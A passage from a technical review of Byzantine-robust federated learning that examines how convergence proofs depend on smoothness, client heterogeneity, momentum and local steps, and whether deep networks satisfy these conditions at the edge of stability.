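$$\frac{\bar J^2}{\mu'}\left(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)\left(p+\log\frac{2(n-f)T}{\delta}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $\bar J$ bounds how fast the model's output changes with its parameters, and $\mu'$ is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant of the honest loss. The floor now depends on how much the clients' true functions differ.

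The nonlinear proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their inputs from the same distribution, that $\bar J$ is finite, that the prediction errors don't have heavy tails, and that the honest loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Toso and colleagues point out that heavily overparameterised networks can satisfy the last condition. But such networks usually have more parameters than training examples, while the batch size must grow in proportion to $p$. For a network with a million parameters and a fixed $\kappa$, this can require about a million new examples per client in every round. The paper has no experiments, so it is unknown how much data the method needs in practice.

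### Why label skew brings B back

Label skew generally breaks the assumption of equal features. Let $M_k$ be the average of $XX^\top$ over the examples of class $k$. For client $i$, with class proportions $q_{ik}$, the average of $XX^\top$ is $\sum_k q_{ik}M_k$, which generally differs between clients unless the classes have the same $M_k$ or the clients have the same class mix. In the nonlinear case, a client that holds only pictures of the digit 3 has different inputs from one that holds only 8s.

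Suppose a feature is non-zero only for one of ten equally common classes. A client's curvature in the corresponding parameter is then proportional to its share of that class, and $B^2$ is at least the variance of this share divided by its squared mean. By the Dirichlet covariance formula, the expected value is $9/(A+1)$, where $A$ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. For symmetric draws this gives:

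| $\alpha$ | $B^2$ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 48% |

Larger batches do not change these numbers, because the differences come from the class mixes, not sampling. The values of $B^2$ are the same as those for orthogonal class gradients in the previous section. There, with four Byzantine clients out of 17, the condition of Karimireddy and colleagues failed for all three splits. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ is thirty times weaker. With the trimmed mean, it holds for $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=10$ but fails for $\alpha=0.1$.

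Toso and colleagues note that features with a known covariance can be rescaled to satisfy their assumption, a step called whitening. But rescaling does not remove the differences between clients. Suppose $y=x$ at two hospitals, but $x^2$ averages 1 at the first and 4 at the second. If the second hospital halves its feature, both have the same curvature, but its correct parameter becomes 2 while the first hospital's is still 1. This replaces a difference in curvature with a difference in optimum, so $B$ falls and $G$ rises. If both hospitals instead use one common scale, their curvatures still differ.

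Under pure label skew, reweighting the loss can remove the differences between honest clients' gradients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* has each client weight its classes so that its effective class mix matches a common target. As the number of examples grows, all honest gradients approach the same weighted sum of class gradients, so their dissimilarity goes to zero. The method requires every honest client to have examples of every class, so it can't be used when each client holds only one digit.

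The common target also creates a new vulnerability, because Byzantine clients contribute to it. They shift the target furthest by putting all their weight on the class that is rarest among honest clients. With ten equally common classes and 20% Byzantine clients, averaging the contributions would raise one class's share of the training objective from 10% to 28% and lower each of the others to 8%.

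## Where the convergence proofs use smoothness

The proofs need a smoothness condition to show that training reaches the error floor, although no such condition can lower the floor. For training with full gradients, the proof uses smoothness once, to bound how much the honest loss can change in a single step.

### One step of robust gradient descent

Suppose the honest loss is $L$-smooth. Then it can curve upwards no faster than a parabola with second derivative $L$:

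$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta')\le \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)+\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta),\,\theta'-\theta\rangle+\frac L2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

The first two terms on the right are what the loss would be if the slope were constant, and the last term is the most that curvature can add.

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues apply this inequality to one training step. The server moves from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma R_t$, where $R_t$ is the aggregate. Write $\bar g_t$ for the honest mean gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$. Then

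$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})-\gamma\langle\bar g_t,R_t\rangle+\frac{\gamma^2L}{2}\|R_t\|^2 .$$

The identity $2\langle a,b\rangle=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-\|a-b\|^2$ replaces the inner product with squared lengths:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})-\frac\gamma2\|\bar g_t\|^2-\frac\gamma2(1-\gamma L)\|R_t\|^2+\frac\gamma2\|R_t-\bar g_t\|^2 .$$

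With $\gamma=1/L$, the term in $\|R_t\|^2$ disappears:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})-\frac1{2L}\|\bar g_t\|^2+\frac1{2L}\|R_t-\bar g_t\|^2 .$$

So the loss must fall whenever the aggregation error is smaller in norm than the honest gradient. Suppose the honest loss is $\theta^2$, so $L=2$ and the step size $1/L$ is $1/2$. At $\theta=3$, the loss is 9 and the gradient is 6. An exact aggregate moves $\theta$ to 0, and the loss falls by $36/4=9$. If Byzantine clients lower the aggregate to 4, the error is 2 and the loss falls by $(36-4)/4=8$. If they raise it to 13, the error is 7 and the loss rises by $(49-36)/4=3.25$. The inequality is exact in this example because the parabola has curvature $L$ everywhere.

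The robustness coefficient and the dissimilarity condition now limit the aggregation error:

$$\|R_t-\bar g_t\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\bar g_t\|^2 .$$

Inserting this, multiplying by $2L$ and rearranging gives

$$(1-\kappa B^2)\|\bar g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+2L\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\big).$$

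When the inequalities for $T$ rounds are added up, every intermediate loss cancels. What remains is the total drop in the loss, which cannot exceed the excess loss at the start, $F_0$. If $\kappa B^2<1$, dividing by $T(1-\kappa B^2)$ gives the full upper bound:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\bar g_t\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2LF_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

### What L controls

For given $G$, $B$ and $\kappa$, the smoothness constant $L$ affects the step size and the number of rounds, but not the floor. The shrinking term equals the floor after $T=2LF_0/(\kappa G^2)$ rounds. For the trimmed mean with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and $G^2=0.45$, $B=0$ and $F_0=1$, the floor is 0.2. The shrinking term reaches it after 100 rounds if $L=10$, and after 10,000 rounds if $L=1000$.

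If $L$ is unknown, the server can use a smaller step. For any $\gamma\le1/L$, the term in $\|R_t\|^2$ is zero or negative, so the proof can drop it. The floor stays the same and the shrinking term becomes $2F_0/((1-\kappa B^2)\gamma T)$. Overestimating $L$ tenfold therefore means that training takes ten times as many rounds. Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous because training can diverge even if every client is honest. On a parabola with curvature $L$, for example, a step of $2.1/L$ multiplies the distance to the optimum by $-1.1$ in every round.

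The proof only requires the average of the honest losses to be smooth. Suppose two honest clients have losses $\theta^2/2+\sin(100\theta)/100$ and $\theta^2/2-\sin(100\theta)/100$. Each loss has a curvature of up to 101, but the sine terms cancel in the average, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. The step size can therefore be 1 instead of 1/101, and the clients' differences enter only through $G^2$, which is 1. The proof also applies the inequality only to consecutive parameter vectors, so smoothness only needs to hold along the path that training takes.

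Curvature can still affect the error floor through $B$. For convex losses, a large ratio $L_{\max}/\mu$ allows a large $B$, which raises the floor and can violate the condition $\kappa B^2<1$.

If the honest loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$, the excess loss itself shrinks by a constant factor per round, up to an added error:

$$F_t\le\Big(1-\frac\mu L(1-\kappa B^2)\Big)F_{t-1}+\frac{\kappa G^2}{2L},$$

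where $F_t$ is the excess loss after round $t$. Repeating this leads to a floor of $\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}$, from which $L$ has dropped out again. A larger $L$ makes each round's error smaller, but training also takes proportionally longer to forget earlier errors. For $L/\mu=10$, $\kappa=1/3$ and $B^2=2$, the guaranteed factor is 0.967 per round, and halving the excess loss takes about 20 rounds. Without Byzantine clients, the factor is 0.9 and halving takes about 7.

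### Which parameters to return

The upper bound applies to the average over all rounds, so at least one round has a gradient that small. The server cannot identify that round because it has no access to the honest gradient. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues have the server return the parameters from the round whose aggregate has the smallest norm, and they state a floor of $4\kappa G^2$ for $B=0$.

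The last step of their proof treats the squared gradient at the chosen parameters as equal to the squared length of the aggregate there. But the gradient and the aggregate can differ by the aggregation error, which has length at most $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. After many rounds, some round has an honest gradient of length at most about $\sqrt\kappa\,G$, so its aggregate has length at most about $2\sqrt\kappa\,G$. The chosen round's aggregate is no longer than that, so its honest gradient has length at most about $3\sqrt\kappa\,G$. This gives a floor of about $9\kappa G^2$, which has the same order but a larger constant. Returning the parameters from a round picked at random does better in expectation, because the expected squared gradient then equals the average in the upper bound.

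### Momentum and old gradients

When clients send momentum, the proofs also need smoothness to limit how far the running average of gradients lags behind the current gradient. If gradients could change abruptly, the old ones in the average would give no information about the current one.

Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the honest clients' average momentum and the honest gradient $\bar g_t$ at the current parameters, and let $\hat g_t$ be the average of their new mini-batch gradients. From the definition of momentum,

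$$\delta_t=\beta\,\delta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)(\hat g_t-\bar g_t)+\beta(\bar g_{t-1}-\bar g_t).$$

The middle term is fresh noise, which averages to zero. The last term is the staleness, and smoothness limits its length to at most $\beta L\|\theta_{t-1}-\theta_{t-2}\|=\beta\gamma L\|R_{t-1}\|$. Staleness accumulates over rounds. If the honest gradient falls by 0.1 each round, momentum settles 0.9 behind it with $\beta=0.9$ and 9.9 behind it with $\beta=0.99$.

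A large $\beta$ therefore requires small steps. The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* sets $\gamma\le\frac1{24L}$ and $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}$. The number 24 comes from the way the proof combines two quantities. It follows the sum

$$2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})+\frac{1}{8L}\|\delta_t\|^2$$

from round to round. The decay of old deviations lowers this sum by $\frac{1-\beta^2}{8L}\|\delta_t\|^2$, while the effects of a wrong step direction raise it by at most $3\gamma\|\delta_t\|^2$. The two balance when $1-\beta^2=24\gamma L$.

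At the largest permitted step, $\gamma=\frac1{24L}$, the formula gives $\beta=0$, which means no momentum. Setting $\beta=0.9$ requires a step of about $\frac{1}{126L}$, and $\beta=0.99$ requires about $\frac{1}{1200L}$.

The experiments in the same paper used much larger steps than the theorem allows. The MNIST runs started with a step size of 0.75 and $\beta=0.9$, which the theorem covers only if $L$ is at most about 0.011. When a classifier gives each of ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss has a curvature of 0.1 in the offsets of the final layer. Curvature in other parameters can only raise $L$, so the step was at least nine times too large for the theorem. By the same calculation, the step size of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 was at least three times too large. Because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions, the oversized steps don't explain why training worked or failed in any of these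 runs, but the runs don't test the theorem either.

The error floor with momentum is $36\kappa G^2$. A factor of 3 comes from the bound on the spread of the honest clients' momentum vectors, and a factor of 12 comes from carrying the aggregation error through the sum above. The constant 36 is much larger than the 1 in the bound for full gradients, but both floors are of order $\kappa G^2$.

Mini-batch noise contributes a term that falls only as $1/\sqrt T$, and $L$ and $\kappa$ both make it larger. It is proportional to

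$$\sigma\sqrt{F_0\,L\Big(1728\,\kappa+\frac{288}{n-f}\Big)\frac1T}.$$

With 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ of 0.44, the term with $\kappa$ is about 35 times the other term. The noise bound is then about six times as large as with perfect aggregation, and it takes about 36 times as many rounds to reach the same level. The gap may be smaller in practice, since both constants come from a chain of inequalities that are unlikely to all be exact at once.

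Karimireddy and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form in their bucketing paper, assuming that every honest client's loss is smooth. The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* shows that momentum does not require this assumption. Its bound on the spread between clients uses $G^2$ and $\sigma^2$ but not smoothness, and its staleness term contains only the average honest loss.

### Local steps and client drift

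When clients take several local steps per round, their parameters differ after the first step. Each client drifts towards the optimum of its own loss, so the average of their updates is no longer a multiple of the honest gradient.

Suppose two honest clients have the losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac32(\theta-4)^2$, and there are no attackers. The honest loss is lowest at $\theta=3$, and training with one step per round ends there. If each client instead takes ten local steps of size 0.1 per round and the server averages the results, training ends at about 2.39, where the squared honest gradient is 1.46. The client with the steeper loss almost reaches its own optimum within the ten steps and then barely moves, while the other client keeps moving, so the steeper loss has less influence on the average than it should. If the two losses had the same curvature, this distortion would disappear.

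Smoothness limits the drift. When a client moves a distance $d$ from the server's parameters, its gradient differs from its starting gradient by at most $L_id$, where $L_i$ is the smoothness constant of its own loss. After $K$ steps, $d$ is roughly $\gamma K$ times the length of the gradient, so the drift stays small if $\gamma L_iK$ is small. Smoothness of the average loss is no longer enough, because each client evaluates its gradient at a different point. In the example with sine terms, the average loss has curvature 1, but the individual gradients can change by their full size within a distance of 0.03.

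Smaller local steps reduce the drift quickly. With a local step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, training in the two-client example ends at about 2.93, and the squared honest gradient there is 0.018, about 80 times smaller. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves a bound with this behaviour for smooth non-convex losses and honest clients only. If each client makes one pass over its data, taking $K$ local steps of size $\gamma$, the drift adds a term of the order of

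$$\gamma^2K^2L^3\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the lowest honest loss and the lowest loss each client could reach alone. A tenfold reduction in $\gamma$ lowers this term a hundredfold.

Small local steps would normally slow training, so Malinovskii's method gives the server a separate step size. The server divides each client's total change by $\gamma K$ to estimate that client's gradient, then takes a step that can be of the order of $1/L$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the estimates become exact and the method turns into ordinary gradient descent. Local steps then have no benefit, because each round makes no more progress than a single full-gradient step.

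Byzantine clients complicate the choice of $K$. In the two-client example at $\theta=3$, the honest clients' parameters lie 0.3 either side of their mean after one local step of size 0.1, and about 1.46 either side after ten. This wider spread makes a Byzantine client harder to detect, but taking more local steps also averages out mini-batch noise. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed federated averaging with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule and smooth non-convex losses. They found that, with carefully chosen step sizes, the error caused by Byzantine clients decreases as the number of local steps grows.

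The same analysis covers client subsampling, where only some clients take part in each round. Sampling raises the effective fraction of Byzantine clients. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random. In about 2.5% of rounds, or 25 in every 1,000, at least five of the ten are Byzantine and no robust rule gives any guarantee.

### Variance reduction and clipped differences

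Variance reduction is another way to remove mini-batch noise. In most rounds, a client computes only the change in its gradient since the previous round, using the same examples at the old and new parameters. The server adds the aggregated change to its previous estimate. Occasionally, clients send full gradients to correct the accumulated error. If the losses are smooth, a short step can change the gradient only slightly, so the noise in the change is also small.

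The honest clients' vectors now differ by how differently their gradients *change*. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantines*, measure this with a constant $L_\pm$. For all $\theta$ and $\theta'$, it satisfies

$$\frac1{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta\|^2\le L_\pm^2\,\|\theta-\theta'\|^2,\qquad \Delta_i=\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta'),$$

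where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the $\Delta_i$. For parabolas in one dimension, $L_\pm$ is the standard deviation of the clients' curvatures. If all honest clients have the same curvature, $L_\pm=0$, however large $L$ is and however far apart the clients' optima are.

Label skew can make $L_\pm$ larger than $L$. In the earlier example, where a parameter matters for only one of ten equally common classes, the ratio of $L_\pm$ to the curvature of the average loss is about 2 at a symmetric Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1 and about 0.3 at $\alpha=10$. If the clients also share an optimum, this ratio is the constant $B$.

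A large $L_\pm$ forces the server to take smaller steps, much as a large $L$ does. $L_\pm$ does not replace $G^2$, because the clients still send full gradients in some rounds, and the differences between those gradients matter as before. The lower bound on the error also applies to this method.

Malinovskii's thesis combines variance reduction with client subsampling and clips gradient differences at a multiple of the distance the server has just moved. Smoothness justifies this limit. If every honest loss is $L$-smooth and the parameters moved by 0.1, no honest difference is longer than $0.1L$. Clipping at that length leaves honest differences unchanged but shortens a Byzantine client's vector of length 1,000 to $0.1L$. Even if every sampled client is Byzantine in some round, the damage is limited in proportion to the server's last step. This requires a usable value of $L$. If the value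 is too low, the server shortens honest differences, and if it is too high, Byzantine clients gain influence.

A similar calculation bounds how fast honest gradients can grow under adaptive robust clipping. Suppose the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, whose length is $M$. One step then moves the parameters by at most $\gamma M$, so no honest gradient can grow by more than $\gamma LM$. The longest honest gradient therefore grows by a factor of at most $1+\gamma L$ per round, whatever the Byzantine clients send. After $1/(\gamma L)$ rounds, it is at most about 2.7 times its original length. After $10/(\gamma L)$ rounds, the bound is about 22,000 times the original length, so the protection is useful only over a limited number of rounds. This bound again holds only if every honest client's loss is smooth.

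### The assumptions side by side

Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a different training method, RSA, in which every client keeps its own copy of the model and is penalized for differing from the server's copy. With the simplest penalty, each client can move each server parameter by only a fixed amount per round, so a Byzantine client has no more influence than an honest one. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

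Data and Diggavi (2021) allow non-convex losses and local steps. Their server finds the directions in which updates vary most and removes outliers along them. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, such spectral methods take at least on the order of $d^2$ time for a model with $d$ parameters, or about $10^{12}$ operations per round for a model with a million parameters.

In *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe RAGA, which takes the geometric median of updates from several local steps. They prove convergence for strongly convex and non-convex losses if malicious clients hold less than half of the data.

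In the table, $c$ and $\delta=f/n$ come from the older definition of robustness in the bucketing paper, and $\theta_*$ is the honest optimum. The floors marked "loss" bound the excess loss, and the others bound the squared gradient.

| Analysis | Training method | Whose loss must be smooth | Other conditions | Limit on client differences | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Separate models with a penalty | Every honest client | Strong convexity, bounded noise | None fixed in advance | Grows with $f$ |
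| Data and Diggavi | Local steps, spectral filter | The training objective | Bounded noise | Bounded dissimilarity | Does not match ordinary training at $f=0$ |
| Karimireddy and colleagues | Client momentum | Every honest client | Bounded noise | $G^2$ | Order $c\delta G^2$ |
| Karimireddy and colleagues, shared optimum | Client momentum | Every honest client | Bounded noise | $G=0$, $B^2<\frac1{60c\delta}$ | 0 |
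| Allouah and colleagues, *Fixing by Mixing* | Client momentum | Honest average | Bounded noise | $G^2$ | $36\kappa G^2$ |
| Allouah and colleagues, *Robust Distributed Learning* | Full gradients | Honest average | None | $(G,B)$, $\kappa B^2<1$ | $\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$ |
| The same, faster convergence | Full gradients | Honest average | Polyak–Łojasiewicz | $(G,B)$, $\kappa B^2<1$ | $\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}$ (loss) |
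| The same, convex clients | Full gradients | Every honest client | Convexity, Polyak–Łojasiewicz, $\kappa\big(\frac{3L_{\max}}{\mu}-1\big)\le1$ | Follows from $L_{\max}/\mu$ | $\frac{3\kappa}{\mu}$ times the average $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\rVert^2$ (loss) |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | Variance reduction | Every honest client | Bounded curvature differences $L_\pm$ | $G^2$ | Proportional to $G^2$ |
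| RAGA | Local steps, geometric median | The training objective | Strong convexity optional | Bounded differences | Vanishes as the differences do |
| Peng and colleagues (2024) | Plain average, poisoned labels only | Honest average | Poisoned gradients within $A$ of the honest mean | Largest distance $\xi$ | Order $\delta^2A^2$ |
| Toso and colleagues (2026), nonlinear regression | New batch every round | Honest average | Polyak–Łojasiewicz, same inputs at all clients | Follows from the clients' true functions | $\kappa$ times the differences between those functions |

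Whether these proofs need the average loss or every client's loss to be smooth depends mostly on where clients compute their gradients. If all clients use the server's current parameters, the proof only has to compare the average loss at two nearby points. Proofs for methods that let clients move away from those parameters, or that clip each client's change separately, need a bound on the curvature of every client's loss.

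The analysis for convex clients is an exception. Its clients send ordinary full gradients, but the proof needs the smoothness of each client's loss to derive the values of $G$ and $B$ that other analyses assume.

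## Whether deep networks satisfy the smoothness condition

For most deep networks, no single constant $L$ bounds the curvature at every possible parameter value. The proofs only need a bound along the path that training takes, and one usually exists there. However, the step sizes used in practice are usually larger than that bound allows.

### Why no constant holds everywhere

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A single ReLU unit with weight $\theta$, input 1 and correct output −1 has the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\max(0,\theta)+1)^2$. The gradient is 0 for negative $\theta$ and $\theta+1$ for positive $\theta$, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at $\theta=0$. Between −0.001 and 0.001 it changes by about 1 over a distance of 0.002, which requires an $L$ of at least 500. Over a tenth of that distance, $L$ must be at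 least 5,000. The required $L$ grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so no finite $L$ satisfies the condition.

The jump breaks the argument for a single training step. If the loss were smooth enough for a step size of 0.1, a step from $\theta=0.001$ would have to lower the loss by at least 0.05. It lowers the loss by only 0.001, because the loss is flat on the other side of zero. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) point out in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, causes the same problem.

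Measurements of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix, can miss jumps in the gradient. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) gives the loss $|\theta|$ as an example. With a step size of 0.1, training that reaches 0.03 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 forever. The gradient changes sign between these two points, but the sharpness is zero at both.

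Smooth activations such as Swish remove the jumps, but the curvature can still grow without limit because the network multiplies the weights of different layers together. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$. With input 1 and correct output 1, the loss is $(1-uv)^2$. Wherever $uv=1$, the loss and gradient are zero and the sharpness is $2(u^2+v^2)$. The sharpness is 4 at $u=v=1$, about 200 at $u=10$, $v=0.1$, and about 20,000 at $u=100$, $v=0.01$, although all three networks make identical predictions.

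Models with one layer can satisfy the smoothness condition. For binary logistic regression, *Glocal Smoothness* (Fox, Mishkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard bound $L=\tfrac14\|X\|^2$, where $X$ is the matrix of features and the loss is summed over examples. Once the model gives every correct label a probability above 99%, the local constant is about $\tfrac{1}{100}\|X\|^2$, so steps can be 25 times longer. The standard bound also means that $L$ is finite in the logistic regression test Allouah and colleagues used to look for the breakdown point, but it is not finite in their tests with ReLU networks.

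### The edge of stability

On a parabola with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1-\gamma a|$, so training converges if $a$ is below $2/\gamma$ and diverges if it is above. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full gradients and found that the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, usually climbs to this threshold and stays there.

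In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. Sharpness rose steadily to 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked. On a parabola, training would have diverged, but here the loss went on falling, with many short rises, while sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. They call this regime the edge of stability.

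The step size sets the level at which sharpness stops rising. When the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks, a Transformer trained on text and networks with batch normalisation. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so the small MNIST networks in many tests of robust aggregation may stay below the threshold. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to drop at the end of training.

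Arora and colleagues use a loss with two parameters, $(1+p^2)q^2$, to illustrate how training can avoid diverging at the threshold. The loss is a valley whose floor is the line $q=0$ and whose walls are steeper where $p$ is larger. The curvature across the valley is $2(1+p^2)$. With a step size of 0.5 the threshold is 4, which the curvature reaches at $p=1$. At $p=1.1$, each step multiplies $q$ by about −1.2, so the swings grow. But the slope in the $p$ direction is $2pq^2$, so each step also moves $p$ towards zero, and larger swings move it further. Once $q$ reaches 0.3, a single step lowers $p$ from 1.1 to about 1.0, and after another step or so the swings start to shrink.

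Damian and colleagues (2023) showed that a similar force acts in general losses, through their third derivatives. In deep networks, ordinary training keeps pushing the sharpness up while the swings push it down, and the two balance near $2/\gamma$. Arora and colleagues proved that training reaches the edge of stability in two special cases, gradient descent on the square root of a smooth loss and gradient descent with steps of fixed length. In both, training then drifts towards flatter solutions. The proofs require very small steps and occasional tiny random perturbations.

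### The gap to the proofs' step sizes

The proof for full gradients needs $\gamma L\le1$, and full-batch training settles where $\gamma L$ is about 2. The difference is only a factor of two, but it removes the whole guarantee. If $e$ is the aggregation error and $\bar g$ the honest gradient, the one-step inequality from the previous section becomes, at $\gamma L=2$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1})+\gamma\big(\langle\bar g,e\rangle+\|e\|^2\big).$$

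The bound guarantees no progress even without an error, and it allows the loss to rise with any error in the direction of the gradient. On the parabola $\theta^2$, for example, a step size of 1 takes $\theta$ from 3 to −3 and leaves the loss at 9. If Byzantine clients raise the aggregated gradient from 6 to 7, $\theta$ moves to −4 and the loss rises to 16.

Momentum widens the gap between the sharpness that training reaches and the smoothness that the theorems allow. Cohen and colleagues derived the stability threshold for momentum and found that sharpness rises to it for several values of $\beta$. Their version adds each gradient to the running sum with full weight, which gives a threshold of $(2+2\beta)/\gamma$. Clients in the robust methods weight each new gradient by $1-\beta$, which raises the threshold to $\frac{2(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)\gamma}$. The momentum theorem in *Fixing by Mixing*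 requires $\gamma L\le\frac{1-\beta^2}{24}$, which is at most $\frac1{24}$.

| Method | Largest $\gamma L$ in the proof | $\gamma L$ at the stability threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, no momentum | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Momentum, $\beta=0.9$ | 1/126 | 38 | about 4,800 |
| Momentum, $\beta=0.99$ | 1/1,206 | 398 | about 480,000 |

For the MNIST runs of *Fixing by Mixing*, the theorem's limit on the sharpness was about 0.011. With full gradients and no clipping, training with the same step size and momentum would stay stable up to a sharpness of about 51.

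Smaller steps would satisfy the proofs, but training would need many more of them. Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout requires a step size under 0.0009, and training to 99% accuracy then takes at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. The condition $\gamma L\le1$ would raise that minimum to about 33,000 steps, and $\gamma L\le\frac1{24}$ would raise it to about 800,000.

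### Training with mini-batches

With mini-batches, the sharpness of the full loss does not settle at $2/\gamma$. Cohen and colleagues saw it stay lower, and lower still with smaller batches, but could not predict the level. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does settle at $2/\gamma$, which they call Batch Sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[g_B^\top H_B\,g_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\,\|g_B\|^2}.$$

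Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and the second-derivative matrix of the loss on a random mini-batch $B$. For each step, the ratio measures the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, in the direction of the step. They tested it with several architectures, step sizes and batch sizes on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

Swings alone do not prove that curvature is limiting the step size, because mini-batch noise makes the parameters wobble even on a very flat parabola. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the step size or batch size during training. When a change enlarged the swings before Batch Sharpness reached $2/\gamma$, training quickly settled down again, but after that point such a change made the loss jump and moved the parameters to a different region.

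Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. Suppose ordinary training raises the sharpness by $\gamma a$ per step, and swings of size $x$ along the steepest direction lower it by $\gamma b x^2/2$. The two balance when the average of $x^2$ is $2a/b$. Mini-batch noise with variance $\sigma_u^2$ in that direction adds $\gamma^2\sigma_u^2$ to the average of $x^2$ in every step. To keep the swings from growing, the sharpness must be low enough to damp them by the same amount, which puts it below $2/\gamma$ by

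$$\frac{\gamma\,b\,\sigma_u^2}{4a}.$$

Doubling the batch size halves the variance and therefore the gap. The derivation assumes that the swings and the sharpness are independent. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matches measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) likewise concludes that full-batch sharpness need not settle near $2/\gamma$ in mini-batch training, even when the loss shows sudden jumps.

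This is mildly good news for robust aggregation, because the proofs for gradients at shared parameters concern the curvature of the average loss, and small batches keep that curvature lower. But the curvature would have to fall to half of $2/\gamma$ to satisfy $\gamma L\le1$, and to about 1/4,800 of the full-batch threshold to satisfy the momentum theorem at $\beta=0.9$.

### Tests of the descent argument

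Tran and colleagues tested whether smoothness can explain why training works in larger models. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. They trained each model with both stochastic gradient descent with momentum and AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

At each step they computed the gradient of the same mini-batch at the old and new parameters, then divided the change in the gradient by the distance between the parameters. This ratio tracked sharpness closely in two smaller networks where they measured both. In the large runs it stayed bounded, but often at values between $10^3$ and $10^6$. It also rose whenever the schedule lowered the step size, as the edge of stability predicts. A measured $L$ therefore depends partly on the step size, and a researcher who measures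 $L$ in one run and then picks a smaller step to match it may find a larger $L$ in the next.

Their other test concerns the descent argument itself. They multiplied each step by the gradient at the new parameters, computed on a fresh mini-batch:

$$\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_{t+1},z_{t+1}),\ \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

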